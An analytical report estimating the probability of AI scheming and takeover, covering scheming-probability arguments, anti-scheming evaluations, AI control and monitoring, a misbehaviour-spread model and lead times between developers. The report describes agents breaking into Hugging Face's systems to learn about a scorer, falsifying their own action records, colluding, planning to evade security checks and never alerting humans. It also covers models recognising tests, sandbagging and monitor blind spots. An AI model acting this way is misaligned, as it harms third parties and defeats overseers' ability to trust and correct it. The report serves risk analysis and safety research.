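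The likelihood of scheming also depends on when a system comes to understand its situation. Before then, training penalises long-term aims whenever they lead the system to give up reward, and developers can look for such aims and penalise them more heavily. Once the system understands its training, the easiest way to improve its score might be to give it an aim that leads it to score well as a way to gain power. But training works through many small changes, each of which has to improve the score, so it may be unable to produce a schemer this way. Carlsmith considers this objection serious but not decisive, since people have made similar arguments that eyes could not have evolved.

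### What the 25% estimate covers

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he says is a gut estimate. He leaned higher because many aims would lead to scheming, and lower because the story sounds so specific when applied to an actual model.

Carlsmith's 25% applies to a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He assumes that its developers trained it on varied, long, real-world tasks using the standard methods of 2023, in which a model learns first from a large body of data and then from human ratings of its behaviour. He also assumes that they have no powerful tools for reading the model's thoughts. His figure would be lower for training on shorter tasks and higher for more capable models. It would also be lower for the chance that a model both schemes and sabotages its developers' work while they still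 control it.

Anyone who wants an overall P(S) has to add back the futures in which these conditions do not hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the most capable systems have a 70% chance of meeting them, and that scheming has a 5% chance if they do not:

P(S) = 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.175 + 0.015 = 0.19

The estimate also covers only one model, while a leading developer may train many before AI systems are powerful enough to take over. If ten models each had an independent 25% chance of scheming, the chance that at least one schemed would be 94%. That chance would stay at 25% if the models were so alike that either all of them schemed or none did. Models from the same developer are trained in similar ways, so their chances are far from independent, but a change in training method between generations could still produce a schemer where there was none before.

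### Whether it can, whether it will, and what happens then

Balesni and colleagues divide the problem up in a way that is easier to connect to tests. They are interested in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. For the risk from scheming over a system's whole life, they write:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

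With illustrative values of 50%, 30% and 10%, the product of the three factors is 1.5%. The first two multiply to P(S), the probability of scheming, which is 15% in this example. The third covers unacceptable outcomes, which can be much less severe than a takeover, so it is not the same as P(takeover | scheming). One example is a system that deliberately does badly on a test of its hacking ability, so that its developer rates a very dangerous model as a medium risk.

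Each factor calls for different evidence.

| Factor | Evidence that would lower it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can scheme | The system fails at tasks that require it to understand its situation and plan in secret | It may fail on purpose |
| Will scheme, if it can | It passes up chances to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved, or its training lacks features that have led to scheming before | It may recognise the tests, and researchers have few known cases to learn from |
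| Unacceptable outcome, if it schemes | It is too weak to do the damage, or safeguards stop testers who act as a schemer would | The testers may be less inventive than the system |

Tests of whether a system can scheme settle whether it will only if the system fails without underperforming on purpose, because a system that cannot scheme will not, whatever its motives. Passing is almost no evidence about whether the system will scheme. These tests often also give the system a goal and a reason to hide it, which supplies the motive that P(will scheme | can scheme) is about.

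In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought that leading systems were on the verge of being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires. If P(can scheme) rises from 10% to nearly 100% and the other factors stay the same, the overall risk rises nearly tenfold, even though no system has become less trustworthy. Developers can then no longer argue that a system is safe because it is unable to scheme. They have to argue that it is aligned, or that their safeguards would hold even if it weren't. Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too young for a claim that the system is aligned to be a core part of a safety case.

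### Tests that a model can recognise

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure and reduce AI models' inclination to scheme. Scheming is hard to observe, so they looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider written principles against covert action before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from its training tasks, the model's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

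Neither figure is a probability of scheming. A model might secretly break a rule to get a higher score or because it has misunderstood the task, and a scheming model that is waiting for a better opportunity might break none. The low rate is still encouraging about the behaviour that Apollo and OpenAI measured, but less so because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test than if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

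Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence against scheming if a schemer would probably recognise the tests. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being a schemer, and a harmless model has a 98% chance of passing. If a schemer would rarely recognise the tests and had only a 20% chance of passing, a pass should lower the probability of scheming to about 6%. If a schemer would usually recognise them and had a 90% chance of passing, a pass should lower it only to about 23%. Two people can therefore agree about the results and still disagree about scheming, because only one of them thinks the model failed to recognise the tests.

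On balance, the study should slightly lower the estimated probability of scheming for models trained this way. It is also a reason to treat future good test results as weaker evidence, at least until researchers can build tests that models do not recognise or can check a model's motives by other means.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

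OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

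The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the earlier account, based on OpenAI's reporting, that the agents were trying to steal solutions. The METR investigators concluded that understanding the scorer was the more important motive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, made the same point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), saying that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

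The investigators had other AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's motives, allowing more than one per agent. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing resources, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

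On this evidence, most of the agents were cheating to get a good score, which is not scheming in the narrower sense. They sought access and credentials, but apparently to pass the test. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few held back on ethical grounds, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered telling humans what was happening, but none did.

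Much of the behaviour looks like scheming under the broader definition that Balesni and colleagues use. The agents pursued an aim OpenAI had not intended, planned together over several days, and tried to conceal what they were doing. At least 20% of those studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them in experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about doing this to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But they also frequently considered how to get past automated security checks, which protect people even when no person is watching.

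Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, which fits poorly with the idea that every agent simply wanted its own score. Some of these agents thought their score was already lost. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain the cooperation, but the investigators did not look into this. Whatever the cause, AI systems were willing to make sacrifices for other AI systems, and Carlsmith had identified such cooperation as something that could make scheming worthwhile.

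### Why readers draw different conclusions

The incident should raise P(can scheme) to nearly 100% for the best current systems, because the agents understood that they were being scored, reasoned about what the scorer could see, and made plans to deceive it. The incident's effect on P(will scheme | can scheme) is less clear, because it depends on how a real schemer would have behaved.

Suppose someone initially thought such agents were 25% likely to be schemers, 50% likely to be score-seekers and 25% likely to be something else. She thinks score-seekers had a 30% chance of causing an incident like this one, and the remaining group 5%. If she gives schemers a 10% chance, because she believes they would have been too careful to join such a conspicuous attack, the incident should lower the probability she gives to scheming to 13%. If she gives them a 40% chance, because she believes they would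 have joined to gain credentials and allies, that probability should rise to 38%. The first view seems better supported for patient schemers, which have a strong reason to avoid attention, than for inexperienced ones, which might misjudge an opportunity.

The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of score-seeking than of scheming, and the agents seem to have been fairly candid in it. They apparently did not expect the scorer to read it, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning, so the agents had less reason to disguise it. But the METR investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research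 model behind the other 95% or so of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

People also disagree about the terms of the investigation. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the questions that bear most directly on scheming. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says that any important removal was noted. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to what they called extremely restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of air crash investigators. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

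More incidents of the same kind would not by themselves settle whether AIs scheme. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection. Both are worth recording, but an agent desperate to pass a test could rate highly on both without planning anything beyond the test. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them. An agent that gave up its test score to gain access it could use only after the test would be much stronger evidence of scheming than another agent that cheated to pass.

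For now, Carlsmith's 25% remains a reasonable starting point for highly capable systems that meet his conditions, and anything from about 10% to 40% is easy to defend. Evidence since 2023 shows more clearly that systems can scheme than that they do. It also shows that training can produce systems that pursue a high score even when that means breaking rules they understand. This makes score-seeking a stronger rival explanation for good behaviour in training, which counts somewhat against scheming. It is less reassuring about takeover, because score-seeking systems also fall in the "no scheming" branch, where the risk is not zero.

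## How likely takeover is if AIs scheme

A scheming AI system may be too weak to take control, its overseers may catch it, or other AI systems may refuse to help it, so P(takeover | scheming) is below 1. P(takeover | no scheming) is above 0, because AI systems could seize control openly, or people could lose control gradually without any system secretly planning it.

### What could stop a schemer

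A takeover would probably require several abilities that AI systems will gain at different times, such as breaking into secure computers, designing weapons and running factories without human workers. A system that schemes before it has these abilities must wait, and its developer may retrain or replace it in the meantime. But people might supply what it lacks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt imagines the United States and China each willingly building a vast robot army to compete with the other, and the robots then taking power.

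The second obstacle is detection, because developers can have people or other AI systems monitor a system's work and block anything suspicious. EleutherAI reports that in experiments where AI agents tried to hide a secondary task, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of them, depending on factors such as whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning or ask follow-up questions. Even the low figure could be enough if a takeover took many steps. If it took six, each with an independent 30% chance of discovery, monitors would catch at least one step 88% of the time. But a schemer would choose to act when nobody was monitoring it, and a blind spot that hid the first step might hide all six. Catching a step would also help only if somebody took the alarm seriously.

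People disagree about whether developers will get practice on weaker schemers first. Optimists expect any tendency to act covertly to grow gradually across model generations, so that clumsy systems reveal the problem long before a system can take over. Pessimists reply that schemers will try to avoid being studied. If systems can hide their scheming long before they are capable of takeover, researchers could study only the schemers too weak to hide, and would have to hope that their methods still worked on systems capable of takeover. If a method seemed to work on a system that was almost able to hide, they could not tell whether it had removed the scheming or made the system slightly better at hiding it. The optimists' case is stronger if only one generation of models separates the ability to hide from the ability to take over than if several do.

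Finally, a schemer may need allies. Systems from rival companies may have incompatible aims, and one might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it. EleutherAI doubts that AI systems with various faults would automatically form a coherent team, though it thinks they might, especially once they were about as numerous as the cooperative systems. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because none of the agents alerted a human. But nearly all the attackers ran on one model, so the incident is better evidence about copies of the same model than about systems from different companies.

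### Takeover without a secret plan

A system that seeks only a high score has a reason to seize whatever produces the score and to stop people from correcting it afterwards. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company's computers mainly to learn how a scorer worked, and a much more capable system could go much further for the same reason. This is less dangerous than scheming because score-seekers have little reason to behave well while they are weak, so developers can see the problem early. A system that pursues only its current task also has no use for power once the task is over. A takeover would last only if the system's score depended on keeping people out permanently or if the damage were beyond repair.

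Human control could also erode without any attack. According to EleutherAI's summary, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how ordinary incentives could cause this even if AI systems did what their designers intended. For example, companies that let AI systems make their decisions might outcompete those that did not, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might pay less attention to what they wanted. This counts as a takeover only if AI systems end up with lasting control that people do not want them to have. On his podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt mentions a slow decay of human control as a separate scenario from futures in which people stay in charge.

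### What published figures imply

Greenblatt's 35% for takeover by misaligned AI is, in his words, "just unconditional", and Carlsmith's 25% is for scheming, not for takeover. Neither is P(T|S) or P(T|not S), but together they limit what those can be:

0.35 = 0.25 × P(T|S) + 0.75 × P(T|not S)

Even if scheming always led to takeover, P(T|not S) would have to be about 13%. If scheming led to takeover half the time, P(T|not S) would have to be 30%, which is a large risk for futures without scheming. Someone who finds that too high can accept Greenblatt's 35% total only by assigning scheming a higher probability. Doing so is somewhat justified, because Carlsmith's figure covers one model trained in a certain way, while Greenblatt's covers the whole course of AI development. With a 50% chance of scheming and a 60% chance that it leads to takeover, the total would require only a 10% risk of takeover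 without scheming.

The estimates for the disempowerment premise in Carlsmith's 2021 report are also conditional, but they cannot be used as estimates of P(T|S) because they assume AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Many schemers would never do that much damage, which makes P(T|S) lower than these estimates. But a patient schemer would avoid causing a disaster that warned everyone, which makes it higher.

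### Learning that AIs scheme and imagining that they do

In 2026 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued that a natural way to estimate P(T|S) gives too low an answer. The method is to imagine a developer with the safeguards it is believed to have, add a scheming AI, and ask whether the AI would win.

His argument depends on the difference between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on scheming means supposing we have learned that it is happening, and revising our beliefs about what might have caused it. Intervening means imagining scheming switched on while its causes stay the same. Statisticians write the probability of takeover under this intervention as P(T|do(S)). Suppose a hospital learns that a patient has a sponge inside them after surgery. If a prankster had put it there, the hospital would have no reason to doubt its X-ray checks. But it is more likely that the staff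 counted the sponges carelessly, and a hospital that counts carelessly may also read X-rays carelessly.

Roger thinks scheming should change an estimator's beliefs about three things, one of which is the AI systems' ability. If the systems in use at the time are scheming, they are probably smarter and subtler than their developers thought. They are therefore probably better at sabotage too, and safeguards designed for weaker systems may fail.

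Another factor is the difficulty of alignment. If current systems scheme, future ones are more likely to scheme too, which makes some kinds of sabotage much more harmful. A system might deliberately do poor safety research, or plant a hidden weakness (a backdoor) for a later system to exploit. A backdoor matters less if every later system is trustworthy. Roger concludes that developers need to guard against this sort of sabotage even if they think scheming is unlikely, because the safeguards are needed only if current systems scheme, and in that case later systems are probably untrustworthy too.

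Finally, scheming suggests that the developer badly misunderstood its own training process. For instance, it might not be training on the data shown on its dashboards. A mistake like that could directly disable safeguards that operate during training. It would also suggest that the company makes mistakes elsewhere, including in the safeguards it applies after deployment.

Efforts to build trustworthy AI and efforts to contain untrustworthy AI therefore tend to fail together. Scheming systems could also attack the evidence that supports the safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* identifies attacks on the assurance infrastructure, the means by which a company establishes that a system is safe, as a possible route to harm. Intervening on scheming can capture that problem, because scheming causes it, but misses the problems that scheming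 would reveal rather than cause.

### An example with sound and flawed developers

The size of the error is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leading developer has a sound process. Its AI systems then have a 10% chance of scheming, and scheming has a 20% chance of leading to takeover. If the process is flawed, these chances are 60% and 70%. In a thousand imagined futures:

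| | Sound process | Flawed process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| AI systems scheme | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| They scheme and take over | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The probability of scheming, P(S), is 20%. Takeover follows in 100 of the 200 futures with scheming, so the probability of takeover given scheming, P(T|S), is 50%. The process is flawed in 60% of the futures with scheming, compared with 20% of all futures.

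Someone who intervenes keeps the original 80% and 20%:

P(T|do(S)) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

Multiplying this by P(S) gives a 6% risk of takeover with scheming, but the true figure is 10%. Her starting numbers were all correct, but she wrongly assumed that schemers appear as often at careful developers as at careless ones.

Intervening makes the opposite error when AI systems do not scheme: it overstates the risk of takeover. The absence of scheming raises the probability that the process is sound from 80% to 90%. Suppose that, without scheming, the chance of takeover is 2% if the process is sound and 20% if it is flawed. Conditioning then gives 3.8% for P(T|not S), while intervening gives 5.6%. The two errors partly cancel, but the total is still about 10.5% instead of 13%.

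In the table, the flawed process accounts for 84 of the 100 takeovers, although it occurs in only a fifth of futures. Greenblatt similarly told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on optimistic scenarios when much of the risk lay in desperate ones.

### When the correction is small

Roger's correction matters only if scheming is much more likely in the same circumstances that make safeguards weak. If a sound process had an 18% chance of producing schemers and a flawed one had a 28% chance, P(S) would still be 20%, but P(T|S) would be 34%, only slightly more than the 30% from intervening. The correction would also be small if everyone already expected scheming, because scheming would then be little evidence about the developer. An estimator who reached 50% by imagining the circumstances in which schemers would actually appear has already made the correction and should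 not make it again.

Good tests of the safeguards, such as the mock attacks that Balesni and colleagues suggest, could shrink it further. If the safeguards pass, that is direct evidence that they work, even if the developer gets other things wrong. But this answers only part of Roger's argument, because a company that is mistaken about its training data may also be mistaken about its tests.

Discovering scheming early could also improve the response. The developer could stop using the system and look for the cause, other companies could check their own models, and managers or governments might accept delays they would otherwise refuse. But a discovery shows both that a system schemes and that somebody's detection worked. Suppose developers with a sound process catch 60 of the 80 schemers in the table early, and those with a flawed process catch 30 of their 120. A developer that catches one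 early then has a 67% chance of having a sound process, compared with 40% for all developers whose systems scheme.

Roger's argument could still be right despite this, because P(T|S) also covers schemers that nobody catches. If takeover followed in 10% of the futures with early discovery, it would have to follow in about 83% of the others for the average to stay at 50%. Discovery also doesn't guarantee a good response. A company might retrain its model until it passed the tests, and end up with a schemer that hid better.

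Roger is probably right about the direction of the correction, since the same haste or confusion could easily produce both scheming AIs and poor safeguards. The size of the correction is much less certain. Someone who estimates 30% from studying safeguards alone should raise that estimate, but she can't tell from this argument whether to raise it to 35% or 50%.

### A model in which misbehaviour spreads

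So far this report has treated scheming as a condition that is either true or false. A model EleutherAI published in 2026 instead divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into cooperative and uncooperative work, and tracks how the split changes. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce the same misbehaviour in later systems. EleutherAI judges this task by task, so a system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks does both kinds of work. Uncooperative work need not involve scheming, because a system that cheats for a better score could also pass that misbehaviour on to later systems.

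Humans and cooperative AI systems mostly produce more cooperative labour, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative labour reproduces itself and develops ways to evade monitoring. Developers document misbehaviour and fix some of what they document, which turns some uncooperative labour into cooperative labour. AI systems also become harder to monitor as they grow more complex, even if none is trying to hide.

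With slightly simplified symbols, *u* is the uncooperative share of AI labour, *c* = 1 − *u* is the cooperative share, and *h* is the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. The main equations are:

G = k<sub>c</sub>c + k<sub>h</sub>h + k<sub>u</sub>u

F<sub>u</sub> = (1 − O<sub>fix</sub>) × G

F = c + h + k<sub>u</sub>u − δ × O<sub>fix</sub> × G

u′ = γ × (F<sub>u</sub>/F − u)

h′ = −h

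G is the new uncooperative labour before any fixes, F<sub>u</sub> is what remains after them, and F is all new labour. The fourth equation moves the uncooperative share of AI labour towards the uncooperative share of new labour. The prime means the change while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, so the model measures time by AI growth and gives the same path whether growth is fast or slow.

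Monitoring has its own equations. The stock of misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed is *b*, the stock they have fixed is *s*, and *e* measures everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see:

O<sub>obs</sub> = (b + s)/(b + s + e)

O<sub>fix</sub> = s/(b + s + e)

b′ = m(c + h/r)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = p + a × m × u/F − e

O<sub>obs</sub> is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe, and O<sub>fix</sub> the smaller fraction that they have fixed.

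| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| u, h | Starting uncooperative share and starting human labour | 5%, 5 |
| k<sub>c</sub>, k<sub>h</sub> | Leakage from cooperative AI and from humans | 0.062 each |
| k<sub>u</sub> | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| γ | How fast new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |
| δ | Fraction of corrected work that is lost, not redirected | 0.7 |
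| ρ | How fast developers fix documented misbehaviour | 1.27 |
| m, r | Output of monitoring work, and AI skill at it relative to humans | About 1, 1 |
| a | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |
| p | Growth in monitoring difficulty without deliberate evasion | About 1 |

With these values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% in the distant future, when human labour is negligible. At that share, the monitoring equations give an observed fraction of about 34% and a fixed fraction of about 19%. New uncooperative labour is 0.062 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25, or about 0.30, before fixes and 0.24 after them. Total new labour is 0.96, because some corrected work is lost. The uncooperative share of new labour is therefore 0.24 / 0.96, or 25%, which leaves the overall share unchanged.

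That 25% is a share of AI labour, not a probability of takeover. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also warns that the model works best when uncooperative labour is scarce. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one directly, or alarm people into spending far more on safety.

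### How far the result can move

Fairly modest changes to one value at a time lead to very different outcomes:

| Change from the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| Uncooperative labour reproduces about 4% better | Full takeover |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces 30% worse | About 10% |
| Leakage from AI systems halves | About 10% |
| Monitoring effort triples | About 10% |
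| Developers fix documented problems six times as fast | About 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour can spread | About 1.5% |

Faster fixing lowers the share, but even an extremely high rate leaves it at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed. Changing the initial share or human leakage makes no lasting difference, since human labour becomes a negligible part of the total.

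EleutherAI has little evidence for some of the values that matter most. It started from company data and audits suggesting that AI systems visibly misbehave about 2.5% of the time, then assumed that monitors see half of all misbehaviour, which gives the initial 5%. But one of those sources, Google DeepMind's audits, found far less sabotage in more realistic scenarios. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour can spread, which EleutherAI accepts is untrue today. The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. The central result is therefore weak as a forecast, but the table is still useful for showing which measurements would reduce uncertainty the most.

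The model gives conditional probabilities based on misbehaviour that developers can observe. EleutherAI ran it many times with different plausible values, and 35% of runs went well, meaning that the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. At the point where AI labour contributes as much as human labour to building AI, 60% of runs with observed misbehaviour no higher than today's went well, compared with 29% of runs where it was higher. By the time AI labour was five times human labour, the figures were 79% and 22%. These results imply that observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's in only about a fifth of runs at the earlier point. Even then, it proves little in a single case, because every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

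Sudden failures should be easier to notice. EleutherAI abruptly raised leakage to 0.9 to imitate *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional system, Agent-4, secretly works against its developer. Uncooperative labour took over almost completely, but observed misbehaviour rose first, because the new systems needed time to develop ways of hiding. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% took a thirtyfold improvement in both monitoring and fixing. The early warning depends on new systems having to learn to hide. A schemer already good at hiding might give much less warning, and if it behaved perfectly until it struck, an audit might find nothing to flag.

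The model partly captures Roger's concern, because uncooperative labour weakens the monitoring that is supposed to catch it. But EleutherAI chose values such as leakage and the advantage of evasion independently of one another for each run, so monitoring was no more likely to be hard in worlds where alignment was hard. If the two had a common cause, there would be more very good worlds and more very bad ones, and the 35% could rise or fall.

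## What a lead is, how long leads are, and what time buys

In EleutherAI's model, developers can reduce uncooperative work by finding and fixing faults sooner or by letting AI labour grow more slowly. If a company slows down alone, a rival may overtake it, so the length of its lead limits how long it can slow down and still stay ahead.

### Four meanings of "lead"

People discussing leads may have any of four lengths of time in mind:

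- the *company gap*, or how long the leading developer could stand still before another company reached its level;
- the *country gap*, or how long every developer in the leading country could stand still before a foreign one reached that level;
- the *spent lead*, the part of either gap that the people in charge would give up for safety;
- the *takeoff time*, or how long AI would take at full speed to go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them.

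Suppose an American company is twelve months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only two months ahead of the next American one, and its managers would spend half of any lead on safety. The company would slow down for only one month, even though the United States was a year ahead of China. If the government made all American companies slow down together, spending half the lead would mean slowing down for six months.

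Takeoff time matters too, because safety researchers can also work while AI is advancing. The table shows, in months, how the quantities combine if nobody slows down before the takeoff begins.

| Situation | Company gap | Country gap | Spent lead | Takeoff time | Total time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 2 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The leading company slows down alone | 2 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
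| All American companies slow down | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| The leading company slows down alone in a slow takeoff | 2 | 12 | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The gaps are the same in every row, but the time for safety work ranges from three months to more than two years. An estimate of takeover risk "given a one-year lead" could refer to any of these situations.

### How often the top spot changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the top spot by June 2026. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

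These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and together the two models kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days. But if OpenAI had stopped improving its models, it might have lost the lead before the 194 days were up.

The gap between companies is easier to see by counting the days until a rival matched a given model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, led for 61 days until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it. In Epoch's scores, the first rival to pass GPT-5 appears to be Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days later and scored 161.0. The 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

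If OpenAI had stopped after either of these releases while its rivals carried on as they did, its lead would have lasted over three months after the first release or about a month and a half after the second. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year looks like an exception from a time when few companies were competing at that level.

The gap between release dates can differ from the real gap between developers, because companies often have a model for some time before releasing it. Suppose the leader tests each new model for four months before release, and its closest rival tests for one month. The real gap is then three months longer than the release dates suggest. If the rival holds its models back longer than the leader does, the real gap is shorter than the release dates suggest, and the leader may not know it.

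### How far behind China is

The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025, every model at the top of its index was American, and Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. The best American models were closed, so comparing open and closed models gives a rough idea of the gap between the countries.

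Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models lagged behind the leading models from January to May 2026. On average, one had to go back four months to find a leading model that was not clearly better than the best open-weight model of the day, and six months to find one that scored lower.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of these attacks was a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer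 attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

Two other estimates come from an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose finding Inc. Russia reported.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
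| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months | NIST, according to Inc. Russia |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

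AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not necessarily mean the gap widened again. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

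Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lead. New models appear every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways of dealing with this: compare the Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it, compare it with the one scoring just below it, or fit trend lines to both countries' scores. scaling01 prefers trend lines.

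The choice of method can change the estimated lag by a couple of months. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on Epoch AI's index. The leading American model just above that score was six months old, and the one just below it was over seven months old. Epoch's method for comparing countries treats scores within a point of each other as equal, which makes the lag about five months. A simple version of the trend method gives about seven months, since Qwen3.7-Max was 8.1 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro and Epoch found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

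A gap in scores can mislead if nobody converts it into time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The estimate compared scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a test called LiveBench. That gap of 2.3 points would represent about four months of progress if American models had taken six months to improve from 80 to 83.4, and about eight months if they had taken a year. Scores also tend to bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so the percentage gap can shrink while the time gap stays the same.

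Public tests may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. It also notes that leading closed companies don't always release their best models. But AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A country gap of six or seven months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but planners should prepare for anything from four to nine months.

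### What a lead of several years would require

A three-year lead would be much longer than any lead in these figures. At 14 points a year, the leader would need to be 42 points ahead, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. With a smaller gap, the rival would have to slow down. A rival 8 points behind would take three years to catch up only if its progress slowed by about 80%.

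Export controls on advanced chips can slow a rival by limiting how many models it can train and how many copies it can run. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Nine months would help a company that wanted time for safety, but it is only a quarter of three years. Bloomberg Intelligence doubts that the controls are working well, since Chinese developers have become better at adapting their models to domestic chips.

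Better security could make a lead last longer than the current gap suggests. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities immediately, so theft can end a lead of any length. Suppose a rival gains 14 points a year, 9 of them from copying. It would close an 8-point gap in about seven months. If the leader kept its best model where rivals could neither steal it nor collect its outputs, the rival would gain only 5 points a year and need about 19 months.

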